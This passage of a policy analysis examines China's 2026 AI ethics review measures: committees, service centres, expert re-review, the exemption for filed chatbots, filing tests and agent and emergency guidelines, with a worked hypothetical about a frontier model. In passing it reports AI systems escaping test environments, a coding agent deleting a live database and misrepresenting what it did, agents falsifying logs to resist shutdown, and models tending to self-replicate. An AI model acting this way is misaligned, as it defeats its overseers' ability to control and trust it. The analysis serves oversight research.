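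Suppose an epidemic fills a city's hospitals and a company wants to adapt a model to decide which patients to treat first. Approval after two months would be too late to help. 周, 孙 and 周 connect the 2023 Measures with managing major public emergencies. Those Measures forbid using urgency as a reason to avoid review or lower its standards, and Article 28 of the 2026 AI Measures calls for closer follow-up afterwards.

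Article 27 does not help a company that needs to stop work because its agent has escaped from a test environment. It contains no duty to shut the system down, preserve the logs or warn the owners of other systems. The company would have to rely on Article 17, the emergency plan it submitted with its application and the separate national guidance on AI emergencies. The committee has no deadline for suspending a dangerous project, although it has a target of 72 hours for clearing an urgent one.

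### A hypothetical model in 2027

Suppose a company in mainland China plans a general-purpose model that belongs on the re-review list because it can influence public opinion, and the model does not qualify for the exemption for activities that other regulators supervise. In the table, "no specific rule" means that the event does not by itself trigger a review, but the committee could still choose to hold one.

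| Date in 2027 | Event | Ethics review |
|---|---|---|
| 18 January | The committee accepts the application | Required: first decision by 17 February |
| 19 February | The province receives the application for expert re-review | Required: experts' opinion by 21 March |
| 24 March | The committee gives final approval, and training starts five days later | Already complete |
| 17 May | Tests show that the half-trained model can find and exploit unknown software flaws | Report required if the risk has changed; new review and expert re-review required if the change is major, otherwise permitted |
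| 30 June | Training ends | Permitted: early follow-up |
| 5 July | Engineers start using the model as a coding agent inside the company | No specific rule |
| 1 September | The company opens a public chat service | No specific rule |
| 20 September | The company publishes the weights | No specific rule |
| 24 September | Six months have passed since final approval | Required: follow-up |

The discovery in May is the hardest test of the system. If the project leader reports it within a week and the committee accepts a new application on 31 May, the committee has until 30 June to decide. If the province receives the file on 1 July, the experts have until 31 July. By then the model is finished, and engineers have been using it for almost four weeks. The early decision on whether to suspend training would therefore matter more than the full review's outcome. A committee that let training continue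 could still stop the later steps, but it could no longer prevent the model from being created.

The leader might instead decide that the finding does not change the risk, perhaps because the approved plan already mentioned cybersecurity, and report nothing. The first compulsory follow-up would then come four days after the weights go online. Even that date is uncertain, because the Measures do not say when the six months start and give only the interval that should "generally" apply, not a firm limit. If the same model were not on the list, its first follow-up could be as late as February 2028.

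The ministries may not learn much sooner through the national platform. The 2023 Measures give an organisation 30 days after approval to register a listed project. In this example the deadline is 23 April, more than three weeks into training. The province would know earlier, because it organised the expert re-review.

### Review before training and during internal use

The main strength of ethics review is that it starts before the company has trained a model. A refusal after training would waste the model and the money spent on computing, so the company would probably press its committee much harder to approve the project. Starting early also lets reviewers ask for tests and stopping points while engineers can still build them into the training schedule.

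Review also covers systems the public never sees. On 5 July the model in the example has no outside users, so the rules for online services that 解, 任 and 周 describe would not yet apply to it. But the ethics committee has already examined the project and can demand documents about it. The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026) reported in August that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had got past a British test environment. This is a good reason to test models thoroughly while they are still in-house.

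But internal use does not trigger review by itself, and much depends on which uses and users the company named in its original plan. If the plan mentioned only a public chatbot, giving the model access to the company's source code could count as a change in risk that the leader must report. It could also exceed the approved scope, which the 2023 Measures treat as a violation. If the plan already included "internal software development", the company could start on 5 July without asking anyone.

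A committee could deal with this in advance by approving only the training. The company would then need another approval before its engineers used the model as an agent. Neither set of Measures rules out such a narrow approval, and under the 2023 criteria reviewers consider a model's application as well as its design. A developer might object that ordinary use is not research and development, but that objection would be weaker in Chongqing, where the guidance also covers use and supply.

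When an agent helps to build the company's next model, its work becomes part of a new research project. The committee reviewing that project could ask what access the agent has, who checks its code and how to stop it. This gives reviewers a second chance to examine internal use, although it may come months after engineers first gave the agent access.

### Self-reporting and long intervals

The committee relies mostly on the company's own staff to report problems. The project leader must report a dangerous capability, but a suspension would delay the leader's own work. The leader may also sincerely believe that the problem is minor or that the team can fix it before the next meeting. If the committee receives no report, it cannot easily tell whether there was anything to report, especially if reviews at its organisation exist only on paper, as 赵 found in some early cases.

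A committee can also learn of problems through complaints and reports. The 2023 Measures let any person complain to the organisation or the authorities, and Article 31 of the 2026 AI Measures requires channels for reporting violations. An engineer who sees the May test results could use these routes, but reporting takes courage, and somebody must first recognise the result as a problem. The Straits Times noted in September that China had not proposed the kind of independent monitors inside AI companies that Anthropic advocates. Without such monitors, a committee that wants to see results as they arrive has to write that into the monitoring plan.

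The silence matters more because follow-ups can be so far apart. The 12-month limit comes from rules for all sciences and may suit a study that follows patients for several years, but AI can change a great deal in 12 months. The jump in the loss-of-control index that Concordia AI reported took one year, the longest normal gap between follow-ups of an unlisted project. Even six months can be enough to train a model and publish its weights, as in the example.

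马's *科技伦理审查的适应性机制研究* identifies a contradiction between static review systems and fast-changing technology. It proposes that reviewers keep adjusting their judgements, principles and background knowledge, each in light of the others. Jiang Xiaojuan also said that technology is changing faster than the rules, at the November meeting on science and technology ethics that 刘 reported on.

For a frontier model, continual adjustment would mean reopening the review whenever an important test result contradicts the original assessment. The present rules allow this but don't require it. A committee can schedule follow-ups by training stage instead of by month, but this would create more work for both the committee and the developer, and a committee with dozens of projects might do it only for the largest models.

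### Published weights

Suspension is least useful after a company has published a model's weights. The committee can stop the company from developing the model further or hosting it, but it cannot recall copies that others have already downloaded. Many people with copies will be outside China, beyond the reach of its ethics review. The September follow-up in the example might therefore describe the danger very well but do little to reduce it.

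A committee that wants a say must therefore raise the matter before release. The 2023 Measures give it a basis for doing so, because they require applicants to state the form in which they will release their results. Article 12 of the 2026 AI Measures omits this item from its list but includes the software that the project will produce, and a committee could reasonably ask whether the company intends to publish the weights. It could then limit its approval to a hosted service, where the company can still correct or withdraw the model.

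If the company planned a hosted service and later decides to publish the weights, the leader should report this, because it may change the risk. For a listed project, a committee could well call the change major, which would require a new review and expert re-review. But a company that declared in January that it would publish the weights would not have to report anything in September, because its plan would not have changed, even though its committee would have approved the release before anyone knew what the model could do.

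A committee would also have to weigh the benefits of publication. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI, to analyse the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI agents. More tightly restricted American models had been less useful for this, according to The Straits Times. A committee that refused every open release would deprive defenders of such tools.

Outside tests can help a committee judge a particular model. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published by NIST, the American standards agency, presents results from British and American government institutes. One benchmark measures whether a model can turn a given vulnerability into a complete, working attack. A Chinese committee could ask for the same kind of test on the finished model and postpone publication until it had seen the results. In the example, it would have had from 30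 June to 20 September to do this, but only if it had asked the company to wait.

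## Who carries out the review and what happens when rules are broken

A committee will ask a company to delay a release only if its members understand the test results and are independent enough to displease the company. The expert group is more independent than the other two bodies that share the work, the developer's own ethics committee and the service centres. But it reviews only listed projects, and each of them only once unless the risks change greatly.

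### The developer's own committee

Article 9 requires companies, universities and institutes that do AI research and development to set up ethics committees, in line with Article 4 of the 2023 Measures. The August 2025 draft required a committee only "where conditions permit", but the ministries dropped that phrase from the final text, as AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* points out. Article 4 still makes a committee compulsory only where research touches ethically sensitive areas, a term it does not define. A developer whose model is on the re-review list could hardly claim that its research falls outside those areas.

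Under the 2023 Measures, a committee has at least seven members, who serve renewable terms of up to five years. They must include scientific peers, specialists in fields such as ethics and law, people of different genders, and people from outside the organisation. Article 10 of the 2026 AI Measures also requires expertise in AI technology and its applications.

The Chinese wording does not specify how many outsiders a committee needs, so one is probably enough. If a company appoints six employees and one outsider, four employees at a meeting of five can approve a project over the outsider's objection, because approval takes two-thirds of the members present. If all seven attend, blocking approval takes three votes. The rules allow a company that wants a strong committee to appoint three or more outsiders.

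Neither set of Measures specifies who appoints or dismisses committee members, so the company presumably does. Article 9 requires the company to provide staff, offices and money and to take "effective measures" to let the committee work independently, but it gives no examples, such as protection from dismissal. Members must follow conflict-of-interest rules, including any requirement to withdraw, which should keep the head of a training project from voting on that project. But the committee writes these rules, and an engineer whose bonus depends on the company's next model may not count as having a conflict.

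Under Article 5 of the 2023 Measures, the committee also advises researchers and guides them through the risk assessments that it later judges. This guidance is useful when a team has never considered how someone might misuse its model, but it also makes rejecting an assessment awkward for members who helped to shape it.

A committee must include people who know AI, its applications, ethics and law, but it does not need anyone who knows about pathogens, cyberattacks or testing models for dangerous capabilities, the subjects that matter most for frontier risk. It could meet every membership rule and still fail to notice that a developer had tested a model for weapons knowledge with its refusals switched on.

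Medical ethics committees have had more time to gain experience, but their quality still varies. 张's *AI与伦理* (2026), a report from a medical ethics conference, cites Liu Junrong of Guangzhou Medical University, who said that institutions' committees vary in ability. Liu said that members cannot all be familiar with fields such as brain–computer interfaces and stem cells, and that a committee without the right expert should at least hire an independent adviser. The 2026 AI Measures allow this, but leave each committee to decide whether it needs one.

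Committees also lack tools. In its explanation of the Measures, the industry ministry acknowledges that AI companies have too few technical means and governance tools for this work, and that standards are incomplete. *Guideline Released for Trustworthy AI* (Yao, 2026) quotes the industry expert Wei Yiming, who wants companies and universities to take the lead in developing tools such as explainable AI and deepfake detection. Better explanations of a model's behaviour might help reviewers notice deception, but deepfake detection would not help them assess risks from weapons or from a model escaping human control.

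According to China Central Television's *伦理协同规则 中国人工智能治理走在最前沿* (2026), developers released version 2.0 of Yijian, an AI agent system that does part of the ethics review, at the July 2026 conference in Shanghai. The first version handled basic research, and the new one also covers AI, mainly in medicine. Such a system could help a small committee find gaps in an application, but before relying on it to review a frontier model, the committee would need to know whether it had handled a comparable case.

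### Service centres

Under Article 11, provincial authorities and ministries may set up service centres within existing organisations, and they supervise these centres. A centre needs full-time staff who can review AI projects.

Full-time reviewers who see files from many companies should learn faster than a committee that sees only one company's. For instance, they could notice that one developer had left out a shutdown test that its competitors run. They also don't work for the developer, so they can reject a plan without opposing their own employer.

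However, the developer commissions the review and, if several centres exist, can take its next project to a more lenient one. The Measures do not specify who pays or how to set the fee. Centres may also sell training and advice, and no article forbids a centre from advising a company on an application and then reviewing it.

The only explicit conflict rule in Article 11 bars a centre from carrying out both the first review and the expert re-review of the same project. AI Safety in China reports that the ministries added this rule to the final version, which also clarified that centres may do re-reviews. Two centres in the same province could still regularly re-review each other's decisions, and each might hesitate to criticise the other because the other will later review its own decisions.

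CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, has signalled that it will explore setting up a service centre. It already has a benchmark that covers deception and loss of control, so its reviewers could start with technical knowledge that most company committees lack. But CAICT also plans to help write the ethics review standards. If the same institute wrote the standards, ran the tests and reviewed the projects, a risk missing from its benchmark could also be missed in the standards and reviews, with no one else checking.

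### What the expert group decides

For a listed project, the province or ministry convenes at least five experts. (In the Chinese text of the Ministry of Science and Technology's rules, five is the minimum for the whole group, including specialists in ethics and law. In English, the rules read as if they required five technical experts plus those specialists.) Members of the committee that did the first review cannot take part, and experts must declare any direct interest.

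Two-thirds of all members of the expert group must support its opinion, so a group of five needs four votes even if some members are absent. The opinion can only be "agree" or "disagree", so the experts have no formal way to approve a project on condition that, for example, the developer tests the model again before release. They would have to disagree and explain what was missing, or persuade the committee to add the condition.

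The experts mainly check whether the committee's opinion was lawful and reasonable. Under Article 29 of the 2023 Measures, a reasonable opinion must consider the needs of technological development and the actual state of Chinese science and technology, as well as the risks. Experts who feared that China was falling behind American laboratories could cite this clause to justify accepting a risk they would otherwise have questioned.

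This makes re-review more like an appeal than a new inspection. The experts may find that a committee reached a defensible conclusion even if they would have decided differently. They can ask the committee and the scientists for explanations, but neither set of Measures gives them the right to test the model.

Under Article 24, in Geopolitechs' translation, the committee or service centre then makes the final decision "based on the expert re-examination opinions". The article does not expressly prevent a committee from approving a project that the experts opposed. But Article 47 of the 2023 Measures makes it a violation to start a listed project without having passed (通过) both the ethics review and the expert re-review. This suggests that a company would break the rules if it went ahead after the experts answered "disagree", even with its committee's approval, because the project would not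 have passed the re-review.

So the experts can probably veto listed projects, though a committee may still refuse a project they have endorsed. The industry ministry could remove the doubt about the veto by publishing an interpretation that says a negative opinion is binding.

### Which authority judges which developer

Under Article 22, where a developer applies for expert re-review depends on who owns or runs it. Enterprises owned by the central government, and universities, institutes and hospitals directly under central bodies, apply to the relevant ministry. All others apply to the province. The table assumes that the project is listed and that the organisation runs it from its main base.

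| Developer | Base or status | Authority that organises re-review |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Alibaba | Hangzhou | Zhejiang province |
| ByteDance, Baidu, Moonshot, Zhipu (Z.AI) | Beijing | Beijing municipality |
| MiniMax | Shanghai | Shanghai municipality |
| Tencent | Shenzhen | Guangdong province |
| China Telecom, China Mobile | Central enterprises | A ministry, probably the industry ministry |
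| Tsinghua University | Directly under the education ministry | Education ministry |

Ownership determines the route, regardless of how capable the model is. The eight private companies in the table would go to four provincial-level governments, including Beijing and Shanghai, which rank as provinces. A telecoms operator with a weaker model would go to a ministry.

With local review, officials in Beijing would see projects from several leading developers and could build up experience quickly. But no single authority would compare DeepSeek's model with Moonshot's, and Zhejiang and Beijing could reach different conclusions about similar systems.

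Large companies may also have some choice of province. When several organisations carry out a project together, the lead organisation applies, but the Measures do not explain how to identify it. A company with subsidiaries in Beijing and Guangdong might therefore name as leader the one in the province it expects to be easier.

Provinces also want AI companies to succeed. Xinhua reported that the pilot programme for ethics review takes place in provincial-level regions that host national pilot zones for AI industrial innovation and application. The governments testing the system therefore also have a mandate to promote the industry. Under Article 33 of the 2026 AI Measures, each provincial government chooses the department that handles re-review, and it could choose the one that uses subsidies and office space to attract AI companies.

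The conflict-of-interest rules apply to the experts, not to the province that selects them. A province could therefore organise the re-review of a developer in which a provincial fund owns shares. Officials could influence the result without telling anyone how to vote, by choosing experts who are known to be relaxed about risk or who depend on the provincial government for research money.

The experts decide and the province only convenes them, and a province would suffer politically if a local company's model caused a disaster. This is reassuring for most projects, where a refusal has few consequences, but less so for a flagship model on which a city has staked its reputation. Frontier oversight most needs a firm decision in that case. A province could reduce the problem now by inviting experts from elsewhere, since neither set of Measures requires them to be local.

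Moving every project to a ministry would not by itself solve this. The industry ministry also has the job of growing the AI industry, and it regulates the telecoms operators whose projects it would probably re-review.

### Registration, annual reports and complaints

An organisation must register its ethics committee on the national platform within 30 days of setting it up, and provide its membership, charter and working rules. By 31 March each year, the organisation must report on the committee's work in the previous year and on the progress of listed projects. Article 30 of the 2026 AI Measures extends registration and annual reporting to service centres, and directs the science ministry to share the information with other departments. Reports covering the first year of the AI rules are due by 31 March 2027.

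The ministries could use these records to find companies that have no committee, or committees that have approved everything. The records are much less useful for finding a particular dangerous project, because only listed projects need their own entry. The agent in the earlier example, which does AI research inside its developer, would probably be counted only in the committee's annual total, if at all. A province could ask for more information under its own detailed rules.

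Complaints might reveal more, because employees know things that annual reports don't contain. But under Article 49 of the 2023 Measures, the organisation has first responsibility for investigating violations by its staff, while the ethics committee receives complaints and helps investigate them. If an engineer reports that a team skipped a review, the complaint may therefore go back to the employer. Neither set of Measures promises protection from retaliation.

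If the organisation or its head is the suspect, the body above it investigates instead. If there is no such body, the provincial science and technology department does. A private company such as DeepSeek has no body above it, so Zhejiang's department would investigate. If the province had named a different department to run re-reviews, the complaint would at least go to officials who had not handled the project. Provinces and ministries also organise investigations of major cases.

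### Penalties for skipping review

Article 47 of the 2023 Measures also makes it a violation to start an unlisted project without approval, but the article sets no fine. It refers violations to whichever authority has jurisdiction, under other laws and rules. Article 32 of the 2026 AI Measures does the same and names four laws: the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law, the Personal Information Protection Law and the Law on Progress of Science and Technology.

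The Measures probably rely on penalties in other laws because of their low legal rank. China's Administrative Penalty Law does not let normative documents create penalties, so if the Measures are a normative document, the ministries could not add new ones.

If a company trains a frontier model without applying for review, the Law on Progress of Science and Technology fits best, because it requires companies to carry out ethics reviews. Where research and development violates scientific ethics, authorities can order the developer to correct the problem. If the developer has received public research money or made illegal gains, authorities can also end the work, recover the money and confiscate the gains. In serious cases, they can publicly name the developer and temporarily exclude it from publicly funded research.

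The company could argue that it had missed a procedure but that the research itself violated no ethical norm. Even if it lost that argument, exclusion from public research grants would matter little to a company funded by investors. An order to stop work until the review was complete would hurt more, since a two-month delay is a serious setback in a competitive market. The authority would decide whether "correct" includes such a stop.

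The other three laws allow larger fines, but for different conduct. A company that seriously violates the Personal Information Protection Law can be fined up to 50 million yuan or 5% of its previous year's turnover. A regulator would have to show that the company had mishandled personal information, for example in its training data. Fines under the Cybersecurity Law and the Data Security Law likewise require a failure to protect networks or data. Skipping the ethics review would not by itself lead to a fine under any of the three laws.

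If the model later caused damage, the company could also face civil claims, and prosecutors could act if someone had committed a crime. These consequences may deter careful companies, but because they come after the harm, they do not give regulators a quick way to stop a company that is careless.

Reviewers face some risk of personal penalties. Article 48 covers committees and members who use fraud to help a project pass review, abuse their position or neglect their duties, and again leaves the penalty to other rules. This risk gives an employee on the committee a reason to resist pressure from management. But neglect would be hard to prove against members who had read the file but not understood it.

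### The 2026 pilot programme

The industry ministry announced the pilot programme on 9 May 2026. MLex's *China to start pilot AI-ethics review across key industries in June* (2026) described it as requiring companies and research institutions to review AI activities across key industries. The fullest account in English is SESEC's *MIIT Launched Pilot Program for AI Ethics Review*. The programme ran from 1 June to 30 November, and each participating province nominated one or two cities.

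Besides the work on provincial rules, committees and service centres, cities were to coordinate their departments and test the procedures on real projects, using existing guidelines on AI ethics risk assessment and generative AI ethics as references. Central, provincial and city officials were to form a network to share information and warn each other of risks.

Provincial authorities were also to conduct at least three expert reviews of high-risk projects. The ministry wanted to use the experience to update the re-review list, so even one review of an autonomous coding agent could lead to a change in the list if it showed that the present entries did not fit. The ministry did not require any of the three reviews to involve a frontier model, so a province could meet the target by reviewing only other systems, such as hospital software.

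The rewards may also affect what cities report. According to SESEC, the ministry would check progress every month, and cities would submit summary reports at the end. Regions that performed well could receive public recognition, favourable policies and funding. A city can easily count the committees it has founded and the reviews it has completed. It may be less willing to report that it delayed a local company's most important model, although such a delay would be better evidence that the system works.

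Standards are supposed to supply some of the missing expertise. AI Safety in China reports that CAICT and the China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI) plan standards on ethics risk assessment, committees, service centres, review procedures and reviewers' technical skills. The standard on reviewers' skills could help most with frontier risk. It would fill a gap in the membership rules if it required at least one reviewer to be able to interpret dangerous-capability evaluations, but would change little if it required only general knowledge of AI.

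The pilot was meant to produce more than five standards and to test certification of organisations' ethics management systems. A certificate could confirm that a committee has a charter, keeps records and manages conflicts of interest, but it would be weaker evidence that the committee's members can judge a model that is hard to assess.

The new national society for science and technology ethics could also help with training, though it started too late to train reviewers for the pilot. Its first president, Mei Hong of Peking University, said it would study ethics norms and guidelines, promote standards and train people, according to 刘. Article 34 of the 2026 AI Measures also lets such societies write guidelines for their fields.

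Some local rules are older than the AI Measures. The Chongqing science and technology bureau issued its guidance in December 2024 and labels it a normative document, so the guidance cannot create penalties either. Local legislatures have more power to create them. 瞭望's *AI立法地方探路* (2026) described local AI legislation as scouting the way for more forward-looking national rules on AI safety. A local law that punished skipped reviews would give the system more force, but only in that area.

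### What is publicly known about enforcement

The industry ministry gave an update on the trial reviews at a press conference on 26 August, halfway through the pilot. 成都商报's *工信部：正在组织多个城市开展人工智能伦理审查与服务实践* (2026) identified the speaker as Vice Minister Xin Guobin. According to 姜's report, which contains no figures for reviews, committees or service centres, the ministry also promised to monitor AI safety risks, share information about them and maintain a database of vulnerabilities in AI products. Reviewers could use that information if the ministry passed it on.

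The official statements and specialist reports on the system do not give a count of registered AI ethics committees or name any service centre that has opened under the new rules. They also do not identify any frontier AI project that a committee has refused or suspended, that outside experts have re-reviewed, or whose developer an authority has punished for skipping review.

This silence is weak evidence about what happens inside companies. The 2023 Measures call for openness about review rules and procedures but do not require anyone to publish decisions. A committee may have made a developer change its plans without outsiders hearing of it, and given the pilot's target, experts have probably re-reviewed at least some AI projects. If the ministry publishes the cities' summary reports, due after the pilot ended on 30 November, they will be the first obvious place to look for such cases.

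## The exemption for filed models and the other routes to oversight

Outside experts may review fewer frontier models than the re-review list suggests. Article 26 of the 2026 AI Measures lets a project skip expert re-review if another regulator supervises it and takes ethics into account. Companies have had to file public chatbots with the cyberspace regulator since 2023, so the exemption could cover many of these chatbots. How much this matters depends on what the regulator checks during filing, and on whether China's other AI rules cover the risks that filing misses.

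### The conditions in Article 26

Under the Chinese text of Article 26, a project "may" (可) go without expert re-review if it meets two conditions. First, it must be subject to registration, filing, administrative approval or a similar measure, in an area such as synthetic media, recommendation algorithms or generative AI services. Second, compliance with ethics requirements must be a condition of approval or part of what the regulator supervises. According to the industry ministry's explanation, the article reduces the compliance burden on companies.

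Most public chatbots meet the first condition. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, require filing for services that have "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capabilities". The re-review list uses similar words in its entry on public opinion, the entry most likely to bring a frontier model before outside experts. A chat model on the list will therefore usually have to file as well, and the filing can exempt it from re-review. A power grid controller has nothing to file with the cyberspace regulator, so it still needs re-review.

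The second condition leaves more room for argument. The Interim Measures require providers to respect ethics, but only in general terms. The rules on recommendation algorithms and synthetic media list ethics review among the management systems a provider must set up. A company could therefore argue that the cyberspace regulator's supervision covers ethics. A province could answer that requiring a review system is different from checking the reviews. Neither the 2026 AI Measures nor the ministry's explanation names a filing that qualifies. Geopolitechs writes that companies must submit proof of ethics review when they file an algorithm, which would strengthen the company's case, but the Measures contain no such requirement.

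It is also unclear when the exemption starts. 解, 任 and 周 read it as covering activities that have already completed a filing that includes ethics review, so a company about to train a new model could not use it, because it has no service to file yet. But the article refers to areas where such measures are in operation (实行) and does not expressly require the company to have finished the process. On this wider reading, a company that will have to file in the summer could skip re-review in January.

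Under the wider reading, the committee could give the hypothetical 2027 model final approval in mid-February, and the company could train it and use it internally before any outside body had examined it. The security assessment would come shortly before the public launch in September. If the company decided to keep the model in-house instead, it would have nothing to file, and the model would have gone through neither check. The project leader might have to report the new plan as a change in risk, but only after the model had been trained.

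Article 26 removes only the expert re-review. The developer's own committee, or a service centre, must still approve the project before work starts, and can ask for test results or suspend the work. An exempt project also seems to stay on the re-review list, so the six-month follow-ups and the entry on the national platform should still apply. But the project loses its only review by outsiders whom the government chooses.

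The case for the exemption is reasonable, but only for risks that the cyberspace regulator actually examines. If that regulator has already checked a chatbot for discrimination and illegal content, five experts reading a file are unlikely to do better, and the delay costs the company money.

### Systems that filing does not reach

The Interim Measures apply to services for the public in mainland China. As 解, 任 and 周 point out, the Measures do not cover organisations that only do research and development or use a model internally. An in-house research agent therefore cannot use the exemption, but this makes little difference because it probably isn't on the re-review list and would have only the first review.

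The biology model from the earlier examples is in a similar position. A service for a few hundred laboratory users may not count as a service to the public, and even if it does, it has little power to mobilise anyone. The developer would probably not have to file the model or seek expert re-review.

Publishing a model's weights is different from running a service, so a company that releases a general-purpose model without offering a chatbot may have nothing to file. It would then need expert re-review, because its model could still influence public opinion. A competitor that released an equally capable model and also ran a public chatbot might be exempt, even though its weights would be just as dangerous in the wrong hands.

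Some people who advise on Chinese AI policy see the focus on services as a strength. The lead drafters of two proposed AI laws and staff of Alibaba and DeepSeek helped write a 2025 article in *Science*. According to a summary by AI Safety in China, the group argued that Chinese regulation helps innovation by concentrating on service providers and exempting scientific research and open-source release. They also acknowledged that misuse of open models could create "extreme risks", and suggested more caution with frontier models.

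### What generative AI filing checks

Seven government departments issued the Interim Measures in July 2023. Article 17 requires providers whose services can influence public opinion to complete a security assessment, file their algorithms, and update the filing when an algorithm changes. 解 and 赵 (2023) call the assessment and filing the core regulatory requirements for generative AI products in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*.

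Chinese rules on public AI services can keep a product off the market. 解 and 赵 report that a leading app store removed nearly 100 apps with ChatGPT functions on 31 July 2023, two weeks before the Interim Measures took effect. The store told developers they lacked the permits required by China's rules on synthetic media. No company that skipped ethics review is known to have faced a consequence nearly as visible.

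To pass the assessment, providers must show that their models uphold core socialist values, avoid discrimination, treat competitors and customers fairly, respect people's rights, and are sufficiently transparent and reliable. The national standard GB/T 45654-2025, published in April 2025, turns these goals into technical requirements. Zhang and colleagues describe its 31 risk categories as covering content safety, discrimination, commercial fairness, individual rights and service reliability. The standard applies from training data collection to monitoring after release. Although it is only a recommended standard, providers have a strong reason to follow it because it specifies what the assessment should cover.

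A TC260 technical document of February 2024, from which the national standard developed, describes the sampling. Reviewers read at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data, and at least 96% must be acceptable. To test the finished model, testers draw at least 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000 kept by the provider, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable, as in the draft of October 2023. The provider also keeps a bank of questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of those that testers draw. A third bank contains legitimate questions on sensitive subjects, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of them. This limit stops a provider from passing by making the model refuse everything.

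### How far filing is from testing for catastrophe

These tests measure the answers a service gives ordinary users. As under the October 2023 draft, a model that could explain how to make a pathogen more transmissible can pass by refusing to do so.

The pass marks also suit harms that can be corrected afterwards better than they suit weapons risks. A chatbot that gives an unacceptable answer to one question in ten may offend users or embarrass its provider, and the provider can correct it. But a single complete and accurate answer about making a weapon may be all an attacker needs, so a 95% refusal rate would offer little protection against someone who can rephrase the question a hundred times.

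Loss of control is even harder to find by sampling answers, because the danger is in what a system does. Bisconti and colleagues, whose office tests also showed this, cite a reported case in which a coding agent from Replit deleted a live database during a code freeze, affecting records of more than 1,200 executives and companies, and then misrepresented some of what it had done. In their own tests, every model failed at least 70% of the loss-of-control scenarios.

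Filing also comes late, because the assessment takes place before a public launch, when the company has finished training the model and may have used it internally for months. This is early enough for content control, since nobody outside the company has seen the model's answers yet, but too late to prevent an agent from escaping during development.

Newer rules for AI companions, which took effect in July 2026, follow the same logic. A provider of services that offer continuous emotional interaction must carry out a security assessment when it launches the service, when new technology changes the service substantially, or when the service reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The user thresholds make sense for emotional dependence, which grows with the number of users, but a model that can write cyber weapons is dangerous even with one user.

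Zhang and colleagues accept that China's current measures mainly address content and security harms, not catastrophes, but they still see the measures as a foundation. They take the numerical thresholds in GB/T 45654-2025 as evidence that regulators are willing to set safety standards based on capability. This reading is a little generous, because the thresholds measure how a service behaves, not what its model can do. However, the regulator already requires services to meet a pass mark before launch, and it could apply the same requirement to other tests.

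### Guidelines and standards for agents

The cyberspace regulator has come closer to addressing frontier risk in its work on agents. The Straits Times reported that guidelines the regulator issued with other bodies in May 2026 require developers to improve their ability to detect and stop misbehaving agents and restore normal operation. The guidelines list data poisoning, manipulated algorithms, system vulnerabilities and "operational loss of control" as security risks, and they give users the final say over an agent's autonomous decisions.

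"Operational loss of control" could mean anything from an agent deleting the wrong files to one copying itself to another company's servers. The same tools help in both cases, since an engineer who can block an agent can do so for any reason. But the reported provisions set no capability threshold and no point at which a developer must obtain approval. Because they are guidelines, they probably also carry no penalties of their own. They improve on filing by addressing developers and the system's behaviour, not just the text that users see.

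As in ethics review, leaving the final say with users does nothing to stop a user who wants an attack to succeed.

More precise requirements would have to come from standards. On 20 March 2026 TC260 set up a working group on AI safety, WG9. Previously, a group for emerging technologies had handled AI safety alongside subjects such as quantum computing. According to Concordia AI, the chair is Zhou Bowen, director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, and the vice-chairs come from CAICT, the national cybersecurity emergency response team, a research institute of the public security ministry, and a state centre for evaluating information security. At the first meeting, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and for exploring ways for countries to recognise each other's evaluation results.

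The group has considerable relevant expertise. Zhou's laboratory helped write the voluntary framework with yellow and red lines, and it has built a test that a standard could adopt. According to AI Safety in China, the laboratory's researchers put models in situations that might lead them to copy themselves, such as a surge in workload or a cut in their computing resources. More than half of the 21 models showed a tendency towards uncontrolled self-replication. An evaluator could use the same scenarios to test a new agent before its developer gives it access to outside servers.

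TC260's first priorities are more modest. In April, it listed six areas for 2026: grading the security of AI applications, assessing the maturity of developers' security, human-like interactive services, agents, safety guardrails, and data and personal information security. In a 90-page report on agents, also summarised by AI Safety in China, TC260 identified 11 threats across perception, planning, memory and action. Most are near-term problems such as data leaks, unauthorised tool use and failures that spread between systems. But the report includes limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene, which would help against loss of control.

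TC260 proposed eight new standards in that report and prioritized six of them for the next one to two years. The first is likely to be a general security framework for agents. Others would cover testing, connections between agents, and collaboration among multiple agents. At that pace, frontier models may change several times before developers have a finished standard to follow.

Standards provide oversight only if somebody requires developers to meet them, checks that they have, and acts if they haven't. In practice, filing does this for the content standard, but no comparable requirement covers an agent that a company uses only internally. The number of standards is also a poor guide to what they cover. *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (闫, 2026) reports that a vice minister of industry and information technology said in August that China had formulated nearly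 200 key AI standards. That figure covers the whole sector, and the announcement gave no count of the standards that address dangerous capabilities.

Even a benchmark that covers frontier risk, such as CAICT's, may not be used for a long time. CAICT's first published results for 2026 concerned agents that run on users' own devices. These agents rarely generated harmful content, but many did not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. CAICT's test categories for the first half of the year covered only part of the new benchmark, and Concordia AI found no clear date for testing the rest.

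### The emergency guidelines

Under TC260's emergency guidelines of September 2025, providers of generative AI services should set up response teams, run drills, monitor their models' inputs, outputs and parameters, and report significant incidents to regulators. During an incident, they may have to suspend the service or retrain the model. Afterwards, they should audit what happened and update their plans.

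The guidelines grade incidents by the importance of the affected services and data, the business loss and the harm to society. Large-scale AI-generated disinformation that threatens national security would be in the highest of four levels, and a mass leak of sensitive personal data would be in the second-highest. AI Safety in China notes that the guidelines mention AI-driven cyberattacks only briefly and do not mention other dangerous misuse or loss of control.

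A company could still use much of this if one of its agents escaped from a test environment. It would have a team, a phone number at the regulator and some practice shutting down a service. But an escaped agent may no longer run on the company's servers, so suspending the service might not stop it. The monitoring could fail too. Researchers at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and China Mobile found that agents that expected a shutdown could falsify logs and hide errors to keep operating. A response team that relied on those logs might learn of an incident late or not at all.

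The guidelines are a practice guide without the force of law, but China's leaders have also taken up the subject. Zhang and colleagues note that TC260 released a draft in December 2024, and that Xi Jinping called for systems of technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response for AI at a Politburo session in April 2025. Two months earlier, the National Emergency Response Plan had put AI security on the same monitoring list as earthquakes and infectious diseases. Officials could later add loss of control to the incident types without building a new system.

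### The amended Cybersecurity Law

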